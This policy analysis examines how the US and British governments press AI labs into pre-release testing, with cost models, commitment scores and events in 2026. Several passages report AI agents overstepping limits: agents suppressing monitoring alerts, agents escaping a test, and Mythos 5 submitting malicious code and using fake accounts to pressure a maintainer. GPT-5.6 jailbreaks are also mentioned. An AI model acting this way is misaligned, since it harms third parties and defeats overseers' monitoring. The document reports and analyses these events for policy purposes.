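The fines might be modest. California is seeking $2,500 per proven violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. Counting each misled customer separately would produce a far larger sum. The state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost the company much more.

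Refusing a government test is lawful, and California did not accuse OpenAI of doing so, so a future case over a refusal would need another basis. A lab that publicly promised early testing and then skipped it might face a deception claim similar to Bonta's. If its model later caused harm, the people it injured could cite the missing test as evidence of carelessness. Both arguments are plausible, but no court has ruled on either in a case against an AI lab that left a testing agreement.

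Liability suits are also slow. California filed its complaint four months after the attack and may wait years for a judgment. The suit could discourage openness, because Bonta used OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models were harder to supervise. A lab's lawyers may conclude that writing down less for outside testers would leave prosecutors less to quote.

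Criminal law is a more distant threat. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, EO 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The provision is aimed at attackers and would be hard to apply to a lab whose agents escaped during a test, unless prosecutors could prove that someone at the company had the required criminal intent.

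### The threat of legislation and the October task force

Governments can threaten to make testing compulsory with no legal basis beyond a legislature's ordinary power to pass laws. But the threat works only if labs believe it, and the administration has sent mixed signals. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier model releases, then told a Republican member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

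Those signals became more confusing on 9 October, when Trump's new AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters' account in The Straits Times mentioned no statute, regulation or penalty behind the demand. A task force cannot impose a binding duty on private companies without a law or an agency regulation issued under one. EO 14409 does not create that duty either, because its framework is voluntary.

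On the public evidence, the demand has no legal force of its own. Members of Congress were still proposing a national incident-reporting requirement in 2026, which suggests that no general one existed. California's SB 53 requires incident reports, but they go to the state, not to federal officials. Agencies could make the demand binding on their suppliers by adding it to contracts.

A lab might comply anyway, because the officials making the demand belong to the administration that shut down Fable in an evening, and few executives would want to test whether they meant "must" literally. But a company that reported nothing could not be fined solely for ignoring the task force. Even with a complete set of incident reports, officials would learn what had already gone wrong but would not get early access to the next model.

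### Benefits that governments can offer

The government can also reward labs for taking part, with little legal risk. It can share classified knowledge and grant security clearances. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, which allowed it to support classified projects. Officials could speed up such reviews for labs that cooperate with testers, although using the reviews to punish a critic might lead to another lawsuit.

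A favourable test result also has commercial value. When Fable returned, Anthropic told customers that CAISI had praised its safeguards, and a lab that had refused testing could not have done so. A good result would be worth more if buyers such as banks and hospitals asked for a government test before adopting a model.

An offer of free government computing time might attract a university or a small open-source developer, but it would mean little to a company that spends billions of dollars on its own computing power. In June Anthropic promised "a significant compute allocation" to support government testing and research, so in that case the lab was supplying the government.

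Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that officials might use the early-access period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. If the government chooses which customers get a model first, a lab that declines to take part may fear losing those customers as well as the government's advice.

### Britain's weaker hand

Britain formally has most of the same powers, but less of the labs' business is within their reach. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. British export controls could restrict technology leaving Britain, but they could not stop a launch in California. Ministers could refuse to buy a lab's products, but if the Pentagon's contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, losing a British contract would be unlikely to change a lab's decision.

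British courts can hear claims about harm in Britain, with the same delays as in California. The threat of legislation is weaker too, since labs could delay or skip a British launch. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor work that might lead to it. Such bills rarely become law without government support, and this one would do little about development abroad.

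The American and British governments' responses to Anthropic in 2026 show how much their leverage differed. In June the US government objected to a model's safeguards and forced it off the market the same day. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The Cabinet Office made no threat, and Britain had few means of putting pressure on the company.

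Britain's best source of influence over labs is the quality of its testers. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic bypassed the institute, so a leading lab still saw some value in its work. But the US government can interfere with this testing, as it did when it asked American labs to withhold models from AISI. Britain therefore depends on the goodwill of both the labs and the US government, which has the most power over them.

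### Ranking the levers

The ranking below applies to the United States. A rank of 1 means the fastest, the most severe for a lab, or the riskiest in court for the government. An agency's refusal to buy from a lab is listed separately from an attempt to make contractors stop working with it, because the courts treated the two so differently. The ranks for emergency powers are the least certain, since Hegseth threatened to use them but did not.

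| Lever | Speed | Severity for the lab | Legal risk to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | 1: hours | 1: can remove a model from the market | 3: novel grounds that no court has reviewed |
| Pressing contractors to drop a lab | 2: days | 2: could drive away private customers | 1: a court has ruled it unlawful |
| Refusing to buy from a lab | 3: days to months | 5: small for a lab with large private revenue | 5: low if the government only chooses its suppliers |
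| Emergency production powers | 4: perhaps weeks | 3: could compel supply on the government's terms | 2: a poor fit for compelled testing |
| Withholding benefits | 5: weeks to months | 6: mild for the richest labs | 6: low if officials apply consistent criteria |
| Lawsuits | 6: months to file, often years to decide | 4: court orders may cost more than fines | 4: the government may lose, but courts are the proper venue |
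| Threat of legislation | 7: years | 7: no direct cost until a bill passes | 7: almost none |

Most of the measures governments can use quickly might be struck down in court, and most of the legally safe ones are too slow or too mild to change a lab's mind a few weeks before launch. Export controls come closest to avoiding this trade-off, because an order can achieve its purpose before a judge rules on it. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, it would remove one of the main legal objections to using export controls on AI models. Officials would then have much more leverage over labs that refuse a test, even though no law required one.

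## Why labs take part, hold back or leave

Labs weigh the benefits of testing, as well as pressure from officials, when they decide whether to submit a model. Pressure alone does not explain what OpenAI and Meta did. OpenAI kept giving AISI access although Britain could do little to punish a refusal. Meta still had no agreement with CAISI in June 2026, although the American government could have done the company a great deal of harm.

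### What a lab gains and what it risks

A lab's most direct gain is the testers' expertise. In November 2024 British officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because AISI was "world leading" (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials had reason to prefer that explanation, but AISI's later work on OpenAI's biological safeguards supports it.

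A good test result can also help sell a model to businesses. This matters less to a company that earns most of its money from advertising or consumer apps, because few advertisers or app users ask who tested the model.

The legal benefit is less certain. If a model causes harm and the victims sue, the lab can show a court that it let specialists examine the model and fixed the problems they found. But neither AISI nor CAISI can offer immunity in return for access, and the test records would hurt a lab that had ignored a warning.

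Labs that take part early can also influence later rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes early norms about access and disclosure as "soft law" that can shape formal oversight requirements. If the leading labs get used to giving testers one week, a legislature may find it hard to require six. For now, developers have a large say in the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses their private information. A lab that values this control has a reason to keep the voluntary system working.

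The most obvious drawbacks of testing are that it can delay a release and put an awkward finding on record. Since June 2026, American labs have also had to consider that the finding might reach officials who can stop them from selling the model. Labs also worry about leaks. A helpful-only model or a description of how the safeguards work is useful to criminals and competitors, and every extra organisation that holds one is another place it could be stolen from.

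### The decision as an inequality

A lab that cares only about its own interests will take part when

*B* + *pF* > *D* + *E*

- *B* is the value of the benefits, such as expert findings and credibility with customers.
- *p* is the chance that somebody punishes a refusal, and *F* is what the punishment would cost, so *pF* is the expected penalty.
- *D* is the cost of delay, including customers lost to rivals.
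- *E* is the expected cost of exposure through leaks or damaging findings.

Some labs also want to prevent harm for its own sake, which makes *B* larger. The values in the calculation change from one model to the next, so a lab can submit one model and skip another without changing its mind about testing. A lab considering leaving faces the same calculation as one that never joined, except that leaving breaks a promise and so may harm the lab more than never joining would have.

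The penalty term resembles one that economists developed for pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator who asks a polluter to cut emissions voluntarily. If the polluter refuses, there is a probability *p* that the legislature passes a law requiring the cuts. If no law passes, the polluter pays nothing. It therefore accepts any agreement that costs no more than *p* times the cost of obeying the law. If obeying the law would cost $100 million and the law has a 40% chance of passing, the polluter will accept an agreement that costs up to $40 million.

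The regulator can gain too, because a voluntary agreement saves it administrative costs and lets the firm find a cheaper way to make the same cuts, as the two economists explained in an earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). How much pollution falls depends on the strength of the threat and on which side has more bargaining power. When the threat is weak, the two sides usually still reach an agreement, but a weak one.

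So many labs have signed so readily partly because the British memoranda commit them to very little. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a government without a credible threat can expect to get roughly that level of commitment. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that labs feel much pressure.

The model has only one polluter, but there are at least half a dozen leading AI developers. If one refuses a test, the chance of a testing law may rise by only a few percentage points, and the law would burden its rivals too. The developer that refused might even avoid a law because the others cooperated. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) studied this problem for an industry that faced an emissions tax unless it met a joint target. It found that a subgroup of firms would still have a reason to join, even though others would free-ride.

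That result is less reassuring for AI than for pollution, because an industry can meet an emissions target while some of its members do nothing, but a test of Anthropic's model reveals nothing about the dangers of Meta's. Threats aimed at a single company avoid the free-rider problem, since the lab that refuses bears all the consequences. An export order like the one against Fable is therefore likely to influence a particular lab's decision whether to refuse more than the prospect of a law for every lab would.

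### What a 30-day wait might cost

Suppose a lab earns $17 billion a quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month, and a new model would add 5% to its revenue. If the lab holds the model back for 30 days, it loses about $280 million. The revenue figure is realistic for a leading developer, since Anthropic was already earning at a rate of nearly $12 billion a quarter in May 2026.

If the testers' findings and the added credibility are worth $50 million and the expected cost of exposure is $20 million, the costs exceed the benefits by $250 million. The lab then refuses unless the expected penalty for refusing is at least that large. If the penalty is a full month's revenue, a 4.4% chance of it is enough to change the decision.

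| Situation | Cost of delay | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| The launch waits the full 30 days | $280 million | 4.4% |
| 20 of the 30 days overlap with launch preparation | $93 million | 1.1% |
| All 30 days overlap with launch preparation | None | None |
| Rivals also wait 30 days | $112 million | 1.4% |
| A rival launches meanwhile and takes 2% of existing revenue for a year | $1.64 billion | 28% |

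Overlap makes such a difference because a lab already has to write documentation, prepare large customers and find enough computing power to serve them before a launch. If testers can examine the model while this work is under way, the lab gives up little or no revenue. With complete overlap, the $50 million in benefits exceeds the $20 million exposure cost, so the lab takes part without any threat.

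The fourth row assumes that 60% of the new revenue would come from customers switching between labs and 40% from new spending. When every lab waits, none can use the month to take customers from the others, so each loses only the new spending. The last row shows the opposite case, where a lab permanently loses customers. Even a small loss of this kind can cost far more than the delay itself, which makes refusal tempting in a close race.

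The result depends heavily on the size of the punishment, and the example uses a severe one, a month's entire revenue. Anthropic lost Fable for a little under three weeks in June, and its older models stayed on sale. Losing only the new model's revenue for 18 days would cost the lab in the example about $170 million. That is less than the $250 million shortfall in the first row, so the lab would still refuse even if punishment were certain. A real suspension would also alarm customers, which this calculation leaves out.

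The $280 million is probably too high for a lab with no rival close behind. Serving a model costs money, so the lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue. If the next model also comes out a month later, the lab has postponed much of the income instead of losing it. On these numbers, governments could increase participation more by asking for models earlier than by making larger threats, although testers would then have to work on versions that are still changing.

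### Disputes over access in 2024 and 2025

Britain's first attempts to get early access went slowly. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (The Next Web, 2023) pointed out that it was unclear at the time what the companies had agreed to share.

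In spring 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving AISI access for pre-release testing. Anthropic had not yet given access either, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

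Clegg had a point about duplication, because a second government test can take as much of a lab's time as the first but adds less unless the second tester knows something the first does not. AISI therefore has a reason to specialise in work that its American counterpart cannot match.

The Politico report may have made the labs look less cooperative than they were. People at AISI and at one lab reportedly said in private that the report was wrong, and that developers besides Google DeepMind were already sharing unreleased models but could not discuss them. AISI reported in 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies.

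By November 2024 the institute had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI. Some had probably already been released, because AISI had tested publicly available models in April, but access had clearly improved. Two good explanations are that AISI had more staff and results to offer the labs, and that the British government had promised legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing, as Hersey noted. Two years later Britain still had no such law, yet labs had kept submitting models. That suggests the testers' expertise mattered more than the threat of legislation, at least for the labs that already took part.

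Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, until weeks later. The company called the first release experimental. In August, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models.

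*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the Seoul text commits signatories to assess a model's risks before deploying it. A lab that calls a launch experimental can argue that deployment hasn't begun. This is attractive to the lab because it can win users immediately and finish the safety paperwork later. The label doesn't protect the public, since people with bad intentions can use an experimental model too.

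### How companies scored on their promises

Researchers have scored companies against both the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed on about 76% of the items, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators.

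*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

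| Company | White House commitments | Seoul safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

The first column measures published evidence of conduct and the second measures what a policy promises, so the drop from one to the other does not mean that companies got worse. A company can score well on the second and then break its word. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The researchers also disclosed a possible conflict of interest in the rankings, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the policy of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

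One White House indicator, on sharing information with government, bears directly on testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for it, because they had signed memoranda with the American institute. The other 14 companies scored zero. These scores partly reflect secrecy, since Google DeepMind was reportedly giving AISI early access at the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof.

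The scores also can't show whether the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have done more because they signed, or they may have signed early because they were already doing more. The authors think the second explanation is more likely for the early signatories.

Companies have also revised their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of their safety policies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are counted as changes. When companies gave some explanation for a revision, they did not clearly mention 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

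One of the weakened promises was about government testing. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second contains only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's list of changes did not mention the difference. OpenAI has still given AISI extensive access since then, but it seems to have made that access easier to end, because ending it would no longer break a promise.

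Zhu's numbers need some caution. Language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and nobody other than the author coded the documents by hand. The models were versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. The change in OpenAI's text is easier to trust, because anyone can compare the two versions.

### Meta, xAI and the open-weight developers

In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Reuters in *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described Meta as the only major American developer without a formal CAISI agreement and its talks with the Commerce Department as tense. Meta responded that it hoped to sign soon (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement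 soon'*). It is unclear whether it has signed since.

Duplication can't explain this delay, because Clegg had said Meta preferred to deal with the American institute. Meta may gain less from a test than labs that sell mainly to businesses, since it makes most of its money from advertising. It refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, but it has made other safety promises. The 2026 revision of its own safety policy added 57 commitments, the most Zhu found in any revision.

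xAI has had an agreement with CAISI since May 2026, so it is no longer outside the American system. Its written promises are less stable. Zhu found that the company had revised its safety policy four times without publishing an explanation of any revision. The latest, in June 2026, weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10. An outsider who wanted to know whether xAI had kept its word would first have to work out which version applied.

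Meta has since made a further commitment, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which like xAI is one of Elon Musk's companies. The six each agreed with the White House to hire an external safety auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

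A lab may find a private auditor less threatening than a government tester because it can choose the firm, negotiate what the auditor sees and perhaps keep the report confidential. But this control gives the auditor a conflict of interest, and a private firm may lack the government's classified knowledge.

Open-weight developers have the least reason to take part. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so a developer gains little from learning how to improve them. The public would gain more from an early test, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, but that benefit does not go to the developer. The White House framework also reportedly does not cover open models.

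Several of these developers have not followed through on their promises. Eight of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a safety policy by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI). France's Mistral had not published one either, although it had signed the EU code. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

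Governments can still test open models without permission once they are public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. American officials have few ways to make a Chinese developer wait for a test, because the developer doesn't need an American licence to publish a model. Testing after release can warn defenders about what the model can do, but the developer can no longer change the copies already in use.

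### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute is partly about contact with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The case shows what can happen when a lab and its employees disagree about how much outsiders should know, although METR is not a government body and OpenAI did not withdraw from a testing agreement.

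OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not publish the details. Some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to reports cited in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

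Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further explanation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described Korbak as the technical point of contact for METR's investigation. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he had made every effort to follow them.

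The other two gave different explanations. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He said that senior people at OpenAI knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. According to the letter, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Contact with METR therefore played a direct part only in Korbak's case, at least by the researchers' own account.

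The two sides' accounts of Korbak's dismissal could both be at least partly true. He could have broken a rule while doing work he was supposed to do, particularly if the rule was new or unclear. OpenAI has published neither the rule nor what he shared, so outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed him for a serious disclosure or an ordinary conversation.

The main danger for voluntary testing is that other employees become more cautious. Engineers who think a frank answer to testers might get them fired may tell them less. This would narrow the testers' access even though no manager had decided to restrict it. Nobody has shown that this has happened in OpenAI's work with AISI or CAISI.

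The three researchers feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. They asked the company to keep the promise Sam Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked it to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's December pledge to hire an auditor leaves both matters open because it sets a date for the appointment without specifying what the auditor may see or whom it may question.

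## Britain's loss and recovery of early access in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, a rare case in which outsiders could see a lab skip a test it usually allows. Within six weeks, American officials had reportedly asked two labs to keep new models from AISI and then dropped the request. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials or from ministers with an interest in the outcome.

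### From Mythos 5.1 to the American request

Anthropic designed Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences and did not offer it to the public. Jones describes two schemes that controlled access, one for defensive security professionals and one for life scientists. Anthropic said it had developed the life sciences scheme with the US government. At first, only American organisations could use the model. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to reach "a broader set of domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

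About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to AISI, and that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that month that AISI had not received the model, so the omission is well established. Anthropic was reportedly not yet giving AISI early access in spring 2024, so "first" can only mean the first time since that practice began.

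OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. De Zoete said that AISI had tested Astra before its release. OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", so at least one lab was still willing and able to give AISI a model that was very capable at hacking.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that ONCD had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

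Politico's sources were that official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Officials in both governments described the same request, so it almost certainly happened, although neither lab would comment and the White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg.

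AISI may also have missed the models released on 22 September, but this is less certain. Kelly counted that week's launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but Mythos 5.1 was the only withheld model that Politico reportedly named. The request may have covered the three September models, later ones, or both, and AISI could have tested some of the three before the request reached the labs.

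The accounts also differ on how forceful the American government was. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, while Reuters and Stan described a request. None of them named a legal power that the government had used, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department had used in June, so "request" is the safer word.

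### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI

According to ITPro, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic "declined" to submit the model while giving access to similar American organisations, which suggests the decision was the company's own. Later reports suggest that the US government prompted it. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to ONCD's request, and the senior official described doing American testing first as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

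Anthropic's launch announcement also suggests that Washington was involved, since a company free to choose its partners would not need to coordinate with officials before adding foreign ones. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. ONCD's index of withheld records shows that officials sent labs messages about trusted partners between 25 June and 17 September. According to *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026), British officials suspected even before Politico's report that AISI's access depended on the US government as well as the labs.

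The dates cast doubt on this explanation. Butcher wrote that White House action in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But the model launched on 1 September, and AISI would have needed it in August to test it properly, so a request made in September came too late to explain the omission. Either officials told Anthropic what they wanted earlier than Butcher's account implies, or Anthropic held the model back for its own reasons and the request came afterwards.

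Anthropic could have had its own reasons. In June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, so the company might have expected trouble if it gave the next version to a foreign government without asking. It might also have worried about AISI's security, because on 28 July AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. A developer could reasonably have waited for AISI to fix its test environment before supplying a stronger hacking model. But none of the reports gives this as Anthropic's reason, and AISI was testing Astra about a month later.

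The most likely explanation is that the US government controlled which foreign organisations could receive Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic complied. But Anthropic chose the launch date, so even if American officials wanted AISI to wait, the company could have postponed the launch until the institute had tested the model.

### How Astra fits the American policy

The request was that American testers go first, after which AISI could follow, so AISI could have tested Astra even if the policy covered every new frontier model, as the official claimed. OpenAI had already held Astra back for several weeks while it strengthened protections, which could have given the US government time to finish its tests. Jones placed AISI's test in the week of Astra's release, which fits this explanation, although a newspaper's "last week" is weak evidence for a testing schedule.

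Mythos 5.1 could then have missed its British test because the American review used up the time before launch. Officials might also have been stricter about a model with relaxed safeguards than about one meant for the public.

Alternatively, the official may have exaggerated. Anthropic wrote that AISI and the US government had both attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, which suggests that they worked side by side. The policy may have begun after that, or officials may have enforced it only for some models. The dates when each government received Astra would help settle the question, but the press reports do not give them.

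A rule that puts American testers first can leave AISI too little time for thorough testing, even if it doesn't ban British access. Suppose a lab has a model ready 35 days before releasing it to trusted partners and the public on the same day. If both governments start testing immediately, AISI has five weeks, enough for expert attack exercises and perhaps studies with volunteers. If American officials use the full 30 days that EO 14409 allows and AISI has to wait for them, it gets only five days, enough for its quickest automated tests. The lab could restore AISI's time only by delaying the launch at its own expense.

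### The practical losses

Without early access, AISI finds flaws too late for the developer to fix them before release. If AISI had found the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks a week after launch, attackers could have used the same methods while OpenAI worked on fixes. Late testing of Mythos 5.1 was less dangerous in this respect, because only approved organisations could use the model.

AISI may also lose access to model versions without safeguards, which can reveal a lot, as the July incident showed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

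The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute found that the attempt caused no real-world harm. It had tested a version of the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on public models such as Fable 5. With those safeguards on, the model might have refused the challenge at the start, and the testers would have learned little about what it does when stuck on a difficult hacking task.

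AISI made this discovery seven weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so it depended more on the lab's cooperation than on early access. A lab therefore does less harm by supplying an unprotected version late than by leaving AISI with only the public product, at least if the aim is to understand the model. Neither option helps to fix flaws before release.

Testers also lose the kind of help that OpenAI's engineers gave AISI in 2025. An outsider with an ordinary account has to guess which filter blocked a request and cannot remove that filter to test the next one. The outsider may also waste time finding flaws that the developer already knows about.

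The British government also loses some warning. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister argued that the government must be able to understand the risks of advanced AI for itself and not rely solely on the companies. AISI could still study those risks after a launch, but ministers and the operators of hospitals or power grids would learn of a new hacking ability no earlier than attackers did.

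### Public access, outside evaluators and allies

AISI has three main substitutes when a lab withholds a model, and each of them supplies only part of what it has lost.

| Substitute | Available before release? | Safeguards removed? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | No | No | Does not exist for restricted models |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Sometimes | Only if the lab agrees | The lab usually sets the terms |
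| Allied governments' findings | Sometimes | Often, in CAISI's case | The ally decides what to share |

Public access would have let AISI start work on Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol on the day of release, but AISI could not sign up for Mythos 5.1 as a customer. Labs tend to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so this substitute for early access is least likely to be available when AISI most needs it.

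Outside evaluators such as METR could fill some of the gap. AISI can learn from their work but cannot direct it. A private evaluator hired by an American lab has little reason to test whether a model could break into the systems British hospitals use, and its contract may stop it from sharing the details of its findings.

The most useful findings would probably come from the US government, which can test models before release and with their safeguards reduced. But CAISI no longer publishes its results, so Britain would see only what American officials chose to share. Without access to the model, Britain could not check those findings. The EU's AI Office can also test models, but developers do not have to give it access before release.

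### How Britain regained access

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without running afoul of the administration, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day the British government announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*), but the American reversal was still known only from press reports.

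The *Telegraph* attributed the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan said that Britain had worked closely with the United States and that a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles had brought ministers and technology executives together. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met Trump in New York on 22 September, but neither Stan nor Butcher linked that meeting to the reversal.

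Lobbying may well have worked, although a minister has an obvious interest in presenting the result as a diplomatic success. But Anthropic said at launch that it hoped to bring in international partners quickly, so the restriction on Mythos 5.1 may always have been temporary. If American testers had finished with September's models by October, Washington would also have given up little by letting AISI see them. Reuters treated the change as part of a softer American stance on international safety work. The available accounts mention no British threat and no concession in return.

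The reversal allowed labs to share models with AISI but did not require them to. Anthropic could withhold its next model for commercial reasons without defying either government. It is also unclear which labs the original restriction covered. Butcher listed Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again, but the reports in September named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The reports also do not explain whether American testers still test models first. If they do, AISI could have formal access again but still receive models too late to do much testing.

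### The cost to the labs and to AISI

Anthropic faced few visible consequences in Britain. The Cabinet Office responded to the news about Mythos 5.1 by praising its collaboration with the company. Later in September, MPs summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on AI safety, according to Koopman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*. The hearing did not single out Anthropic for skipping a test, since MPs also summoned OpenAI, which had given AISI access to Astra before release.

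Anthropic might have suffered much more for defying the US government, which had taken two of its models off the market in June. In September a lab ran a greater risk of punishment for giving AISI a model than for withholding it, and improving AISI's expertise could not easily outweigh that risk.

AISI's reputation suffered more. Dacombe called the news about Mythos 5.1 "a humbling moment" and described the institute's earlier access as a system of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies. De Zoete said that AISI still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers", and its work on Astra supports this, at least for OpenAI. Several staff had reportedly taken leave because of stress. Koopman linked this to the pace of AI development, and there is no evidence that the loss of access caused it.

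A longer interruption would probably have done more harm. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and much of their value to the government and the labs comes from working on models that few outsiders have seen. If they saw fewer of these models, their advice would be less useful to the next lab that considered giving them access. AISI's influence could then decline even if nobody formally ended an agreement.

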